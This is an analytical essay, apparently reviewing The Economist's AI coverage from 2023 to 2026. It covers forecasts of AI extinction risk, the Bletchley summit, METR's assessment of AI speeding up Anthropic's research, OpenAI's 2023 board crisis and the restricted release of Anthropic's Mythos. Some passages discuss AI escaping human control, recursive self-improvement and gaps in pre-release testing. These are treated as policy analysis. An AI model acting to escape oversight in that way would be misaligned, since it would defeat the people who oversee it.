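| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems (happened) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (happened) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts (happened) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
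| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. They gave the four results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts were further off on green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.6m tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32m, but the real figure was 0.01m. Perhaps the experts expected more change in every field, and this made them more accurate on AI. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple rule that predicts no change.

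The Forecasting Research Institute then looked for a link between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk, and found almost none. That removes The Economist's reason for preferring 0.38% to 3%, but it isn't a reason to prefer 3%. A forecaster could have been wrong about how soon clever machines would arrive and right that people would keep them under control. But a superforecaster who gave a low number because such machines seemed remote now has cause to raise it. The next large group of questions falls due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human intelligence across the board) exists. Superforecasters thought this 1% likely and experts 9%.

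### Three arguments before the summit

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, announced a global summit on AI safety soon after the extinction statement. It took place on November 1st and 2nd at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and his colleagues broke German codes. The Economist's *The world wants to regulate AI, but does not quite know how* (2023) previewed the summit in the October 28th issue. The piece was a reported article from the Business section, so its judgments were not formally the newspaper's own.

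The article, which ran in print as *Of evils and evals*, found an unusual willingness to act. Some models can run on a laptop, so strict rules in one country achieve little if others stay lax. America wanted to stop Europe from setting the world's standards, and neither wanted China to get ahead. Even the companies were lobbying for regulation, because they feared that competition would make them reckless. But Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said there was nothing "approaching consensus as to what the problems are".

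Governments disagreed first about what to worry about. Amodei had told American senators in July that within a few years AI could supply all the information needed to make a biological weapon. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, thought the danger was convincing falsehoods, and read the Senate one that GPT-4 had written, a news item about extraterrestrials secretly manipulating Congress. Evaluations of AI models might have shown which fear deserved more attention, but The Economist called them "still more art than science". Companies preferred narrow rules aimed at extreme risks.

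The question of what to regulate was just as contentious. Technology firms mostly wanted regulators to examine only frontier models, and Microsoft suggested requiring a licence for any model above a certain level of performance. Most firms also argued that the law should govern uses of AI rather than models, with strict rules for health care and light ones for office software. Existing laws would then cover most cases. This would suit a company that sells one general model to thousands of customers, since each customer would be legally responsible for its own use. But the approach is hard to apply to general models, because the same model that drafts an office memo may be able to explain how to grow a pathogen. ChatGPT had given European lawmakers second thoughts for similar reasons, and the European Parliament wanted developers to test large language models for effects on health and human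 rights.

America and Britain wanted existing agencies to handle enforcement, while the EU wanted a new one. The White House had already persuaded 15 developers to promise internal and external testing before release, but the promises were voluntary. Some executives wanted an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which informs governments about research on global warming. But climate scientists publish most of what the IPCC needs, whereas much of the important evidence about a new AI model belongs to the company that made it. An AI panel without access to the models would therefore lag behind the debate.

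The Economist expected little from the summit, which one organiser described as "a conversation". The article suggested that, at best, leaders might endorse the voluntary promises, recommend an IPCC for AI and extend the work of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce to other countries. It said this would be "a useful first step".

### What Bletchley produced

Satariano and Specia reported that all 28 countries at the Bletchley summit, including America and China, signed a declaration warning of the dangers of advanced AI. Governments also agreed to set up a panel of experts inspired by the UN's climate panel, according to Quartz. According to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, the most concrete result was an agreement that lets governments test models for safety before release. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft signed this non-binding agreement, as did Meta,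 whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement.

Britain would do its share of the testing through a new AI Safety Institute. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) recorded that Sunak had announced the institute on October 26th. Its remit ran from bias and misinformation to the unlikely case of humanity losing control of AI completely. Sunak did not say whether the law would require companies to hand over their models. In a speech quoted by ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), he said, "The U.K.'s answer is not to rush to regulate."

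Dragos Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, told the reporters that it made no sense to see a substantial risk and "then you do nothing about it". Marietje Schaake, a former member of the parliament, said AI was already causing problems and needed democratic regulation now. Hassabis defended the focus on the future, saying nobody should wait until human-level AI is about to arrive to discuss its risks.

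Tudorache's complaint is a little unfair. In April The Economist had proposed stricter measures only if there was plausible evidence of existential risk, and somebody has to look for that evidence. An institute that tests frontier models is a sensible place to start, and it can be set up before anyone knows what the rules should be. Ciaran Martin of Oxford University took roughly this view in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, judging that the summit had moved the world forward "for all the carping". But testing without legal force depends on the goodwill of the company being tested, and the summit did not settle what anyone would do if a model failed.

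### Testing and self-improvement in 2026

In April 2023 The Economist's science writers reported that few researchers thought a threatening superintelligence was close. On June 7th 2026 the science section published *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an article about recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Holden Karnofsky had thought this plausible in 2023. The article reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had written more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its programming agent in February 2025.

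Writing code is only part of research, since somebody must still decide what to try and judge whether it worked. In November METR, an independent evaluator that grew out of the Alignment Research Centre, which had tested GPT-4, provided a better measure. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

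The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. AI may also improve fastest on tasks with clear answers. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

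Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought a naive extrapolation put full self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But a doubling is much smaller than the explosion people feared in 2023. AI Impacts had asked the researchers it surveyed about an argument that automated research could make progress more than ten times faster within five years, and 54% gave it at least about an even chance of being broadly right. Matt Clancy replied that the last tasks left to people would hold everything back, and he may still be right. METR's finding shows only that a large speed-up can come well before those tasks disappear.

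In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An outsider could make that judgment because Anthropic had written down a threshold, which The Economist never did for its "plausible evidence".

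By then The Economist had changed its mind about tests before release. Its early July 2026 leader, *America should not imprison frontier AI*, observed that new rules often follow disasters, as the Securities and Exchange Commission followed the crash that began the Depression. AI had not caused a calamity, it said, "but it might". Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were extraordinarily good at hacking and might become capable advisers to bioterrorists. The newspaper therefore found it understandable that the Trump administration wanted to act before a disaster.

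The Economist thought the administration had acted badly. In June officials had put export controls on Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, and then abruptly lifted them on June 30th. The Economist argued that a permanent block would not work, because China's best models were only months behind and anyone could download most of them. A block would also cause trouble later, it argued, because societies adapt better to a series of small improvements than to several generations of AI arriving at once. Meanwhile, the few people with access would gain great power.

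The Economist therefore accepted a period of evaluation followed by a staggered release to trusted institutions, and wanted formal rules for both. Elected politicians would decide how much risk to tolerate, and industry bodies would do the technical work under government oversight, as they do in finance and electric power. In April 2023 the newspaper had wanted disclosure and inspections, and had left a dedicated regulator for later. Its new position was closer to Harari's demand for safety checks before release. It changed its position because of hacking and biological weapons, and did not mention machines escaping human control.

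METR's experience at Anthropic suggests two difficulties with the plan. First, an industry body would have to publish findings that its members want to keep secret, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to black out the most useful evidence. Second, evaluation before release is meant to keep dangerous models from the public, but a company can use its newest model in-house to build the next one long before it releases either. The pause letter, whatever its other faults, would have applied at that stage because it was about training.

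## November 2023: the crisis at OpenAI

Two weeks after OpenAI and its rivals agreed at Bletchley Park to let governments test their models, OpenAI's board sacked the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. In a statement on November 17th, OpenAI (2023) said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had made it hard for them to do their job, but it gave no examples. Within five days Altman had his post back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were losing their seats.

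### A board that answered to humanity

The Economist's explainer from that week, *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, describes the arrangement that gave the directors this power. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. They pledged $1bn, but OpenAI says only about $130m arrived. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for computing power and staff. Investors in the subsidiary could earn up to 100 times their stake, and any profit beyond that would go to the non-profit.

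Microsoft invested $13bn for a 49% stake but got no seat on the board. Its licence covered only technology short of AGI, and the board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. On paper, six people with a duty to "humanity" could put the company's most valuable invention out of its biggest investor's reach. The board also chose its own members.

Three of the board's six members ran the company: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University think-tank. Sutskever sided with the three outsiders, giving them a majority.

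Satya Nadella, Microsoft's boss, learned of the sacking minutes before Altman did. On November 19th the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive. The next day Nadella offered Altman and his colleagues a new laboratory at Microsoft, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it. By the 21st the board had agreed to Altman's return under a new board led by Bret Taylor, a former co-head of Salesforce. Larry Summers, an economist, joined him, and D'Angelo stayed.

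### Doomers and boomers

While Altman still seemed bound for Microsoft, The Economist published a reported article, *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*, which described the crisis as part of a larger quarrel between "doomers" and "boomers". The article's doomers think that unchecked AI poses an existential risk and want stricter rules. Many had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The article's example was Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Boomers play down the danger and want AI to develop faster. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, led them, and Yann LeCun of Meta and start-ups such as Mistral also argued for lighter regulation. Altman sided partly with each group, calling for guardrails while hurrying out new products.

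The Economist then suggested that money explained part of the split. The doomers were mostly well-funded early leaders with proprietary models. The boomers were mostly smaller firms trying to catch up, and they favoured open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Strict rules might therefore protect the leaders. An executive order that President Biden had just signed required the makers of models above a certain size to notify the government and share their safety tests, and it might in time reach open models too. Some Google staff had warned in a leaked memo that open models were matching proprietary ones on certain tasks for far less money, and that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat".

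The article acknowledged two awkward cases. Meta had released its Llama model for others to build on. Like other boomers, it was behind OpenAI, but it was neither small nor poor. The Economist thought Meta was betting that open tools would lead to new kinds of content, which would keep its users and advertisers happy. That is still a commercial motive. Apple was also behind, but it barely mentioned AI and lobbied for neither side. It made its money from phones, so it had less at stake in who was allowed to publish a model. Both cases suggest that a company's views depend more on what it sells than on when it joined the race.

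The theory explains the behaviour of companies better than that of people. OpenAI led the market, and the independent directors who acted against it held no shares in it. OpenAI had also adopted its safety mission seven years before ChatGPT gave it a lead to protect. Self-interest may well explain why a firm lobbies for one rule over another, but a regulator can't tell from that whether the danger is real.

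The two labels also don't cover the range of opinion. Shear later sorted people into four factions by asking how much AI will change the world and whether to slow it down or speed it up. Someone can expect great change and still want to speed AI up. "Doomer" is also a poor name for the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, since on average they thought a wonderful outcome more likely than a terrible one. The European politicians at Bletchley who wanted laws against existing harms belong to neither camp.

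### "OpenChaos"

The Economist gave its own verdict on November 22nd in a leader, *The fallout from the weirdness at OpenAI* (2023), which it printed in the November 25th issue under the headline "OpenChaos".

The leader argued first that demand for AI specialists had "fatally undermined" the board, because Microsoft and others stood ready to hire anyone who walked out. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but no means of keeping the company together afterwards. If they had held firm, they might have ended up in charge of an almost empty office while the same people built the same technology at Microsoft, under a board that answered to shareholders. The leader did not mention that employees also owned part of the business and so had a good deal to lose if it collapsed.

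The Economist said the chief lesson was "the folly of solely relying on corporate structures to police technology". It argued that one organisation could not push AI forward, court investors, judge the dangers and protect humanity all at once, because those jobs conflict. It also asked what qualified a few private citizens to speak for the planet's other 7.9bn people. The newspaper argued that America's government had a much better claim to represent the common interest and should set the limits within which such firms operate.

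Legal scholars Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) soon agreed, arguing in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* that a society that wants to slow AI down will have to do it through government. Others were less sure that the structure was at fault. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* noted that the founders had considered a public project in 2015 but saw no feasible way to start one. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* expressed as little faith in the "sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation" as in appointed directors, and hope for companies with a more legitimate form of governance.

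The leader is strongest on the conflict of interest and weaker on government. If staff and investors can desert a cautious company for a reckless one, they can also leave a cautious country, though moving abroad is harder than switching companies. The American government also answers to Americans, who are about 4% of the world's 7.9bn people. Columbia Journalism Review reported that critics also worried that the industry would write the rules itself and governments would entrench a few firms.

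### Why the board did it

The Economist acknowledged that "much about the board's motives in sacking Mr Altman remains unknown". Its other coverage that week was less careful, repeating rumours that the directors thought he was selling products too fast and neglecting safety. On this account, the dismissal was a clash between doomers and boomers. In its own statement, the board instead said that it could not rely on what Altman told it.

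Shear (2023) provides early evidence against the safety explanation. Shear had asked about the reasons before he took the job, and on November 20th he wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He did not say what the reason was, so his statement gives little support to the candour explanation.

OpenAI's new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that the statement of November 17th gave the old board's reasons accurately. This counts heavily against the safety explanation and supports the candour one, at least as an account of what the old directors believed.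 WilmerHale concluded that they had the authority to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and that they had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without hearing his side. OpenAI released only the summary, so outsiders cannot check these findings, and the board that hired the firm had already chosen to keep Altman.

Toner and McCauley (2024) stood by their decision in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, a By Invitation essay published on May 26th 2024. They wrote that Altman's "long-standing patterns of behavior" had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and of internal safety protocols. So their complaint was about candour, but the board needed candour to oversee safety, among other things. They also argued that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI, and that its failure showed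 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand "the pressure of profit incentives". The Economist had reached the same conclusion in its leader six months earlier, with much less information.

Toner was blunter on a podcast that week. Fortune (2024) reported that she said the four directors had stopped believing what Altman told them after years of plausible excuses. She also accused him of lying to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that was kinder to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's.

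Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist later that month. They did not accept the former directors' account, and cited WilmerHale's finding that the decision to dismiss Altman had not arisen from safety concerns. They added that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. This is weak evidence of how he had treated their predecessors, since a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal has good reason to be open with the people who took him back. Their reply weakens the claim that the old board acted over safety, but does little to answer the claim that Altman had not been candid with it. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, doubted that the reply was written in good faith. The two boards were closer on policy. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*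 (2024) noted that the new directors also thought AI needed effective regulation.

### Testimony under oath

The fullest evidence came in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman went to trial in Oakland. Musk accused them of abandoning a charitable mission to enrich themselves. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported Toner's testimony that there was no single cause, only a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he later backed Altman's return to save the company from destruction. Altman denied being dishonest.

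McCauley told the court that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also said the board's control of the business was in question just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who briefly ran OpenAI after Altman's sacking, gave the most useful evidence, because it connects the two explanations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that Altman once told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip OpenAI's internal safety board. The department had not, and Murati did not believe him. Misreporting a safety check damages both trust and safety, whatever the person responsible believes about existential risk.

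These witnesses had their own interests. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had cost them their seats, and Murati now runs a rival AI company. Sutskever's memo is harder to discount because he wrote it before the sacking, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* adds that he had been considering his concerns for about a year. Overall, the board seems to have sacked Altman for a lack of candour, and there is little evidence that doomers ousted a boomer. Silicon Valley may have been split much as the newspaper described, but the sacking was a poor example of that split.

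In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict does not settle this point. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge adopted the jury's finding and dismissed his claims.

OpenAI's restructuring is relevant to the leader's demand for an overhaul, though it doesn't reveal the directors' motives either. In 2025 the company dropped a plan to separate the business from the non-profit's board. That October it turned the business into a more ordinary for-profit company, in which the non-profit held 26% and Microsoft 27%. The Mendocino Voice reported that David Schizer, an expert on non-profits hired by Musk's lawyers, testified that the non-profit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the non-profit's stake was worth about $200bn. A stake that large can fund a lot of charitable work, but it does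 not help directors stop a product launch.

Altman had conceded the leader's main point in a podcast interview that came up at the trial. He said the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called that a governance failure, California Insider reported.

### "Should a handful of men...?"

The Economist returned to the question of who should control AI in a leader of April 16th 2026, *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power*. It asked whether "a handful of men", whom it named as Dario, Demis, Elon, Mark and Sam, should be entrusted with the world's most potent new technology. The leader was prompted by Anthropic's announcement on April 7th of Mythos, whose hacking ability could threaten banks and hospitals in the wrong hands. Amodei held it back from general release and gave it to about 50 large firms so that they could repair their defences first.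 The Economist concluded that a laissez-faire approach was no longer politically tenable or "strategically wise".

The newspaper had already held many of these views in 2023. It still thought that private citizens should not settle such matters alone, and counted on the state to restrain them, as earlier American governments had restrained Standard Oil and AT&T. It also kept the lesson about staff, arguing that nationalising the laboratories would not work, partly because talented engineers can move freely between companies.

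The remedy had changed. Instead of the disclosure and inspections of April 2023, the newspaper now described a scheme that would give trusted users early access to the strongest models and let the government require a certificate from industry-led bodies before a company sold them widely. The danger had changed too. Two years earlier, it wrote, people had mostly been discussing potential risks, but the capabilities were now "alarmingly powerful". It was referring to hacking, biological hazards and fraud on an industrial scale, and did not mention extinction.

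The scheme is hard to reconcile with "OpenChaos", because it would leave testing to the industry, and the newspaper had called it folly to depend on companies to police themselves. A single chief executive had also made the decision that kept Mythos out of the wrong hands, a decision The Economist called wise. The government looked less reassuring than it had in 2023, when it had the best claim to represent the common interest. By 2026 the newspaper was calling the Trump administration the "most openly corrupt" of America's modern political era, and feared what lobbyists would get out of it. The July leader tried to address part of this problem by asking for formal rules.

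The Economist acknowledged other dangers. Restricted release would let the leading companies charge more and face less competition, the commercial advantage it had suspected was behind the doomers' call for rules. Firms without early access would wait longer for the best tools and for protection against them, and voters who already resented the "AI gods" might resent them more. Open models were the hardest problem, because nobody could say how to make them follow the same rules. A certificate would therefore give defenders only the few months until open models caught up, and the newspaper asked what would happen if building the defences took longer or proved impossible. It concluded that safety would eventually need international co-operation, "starting with China".
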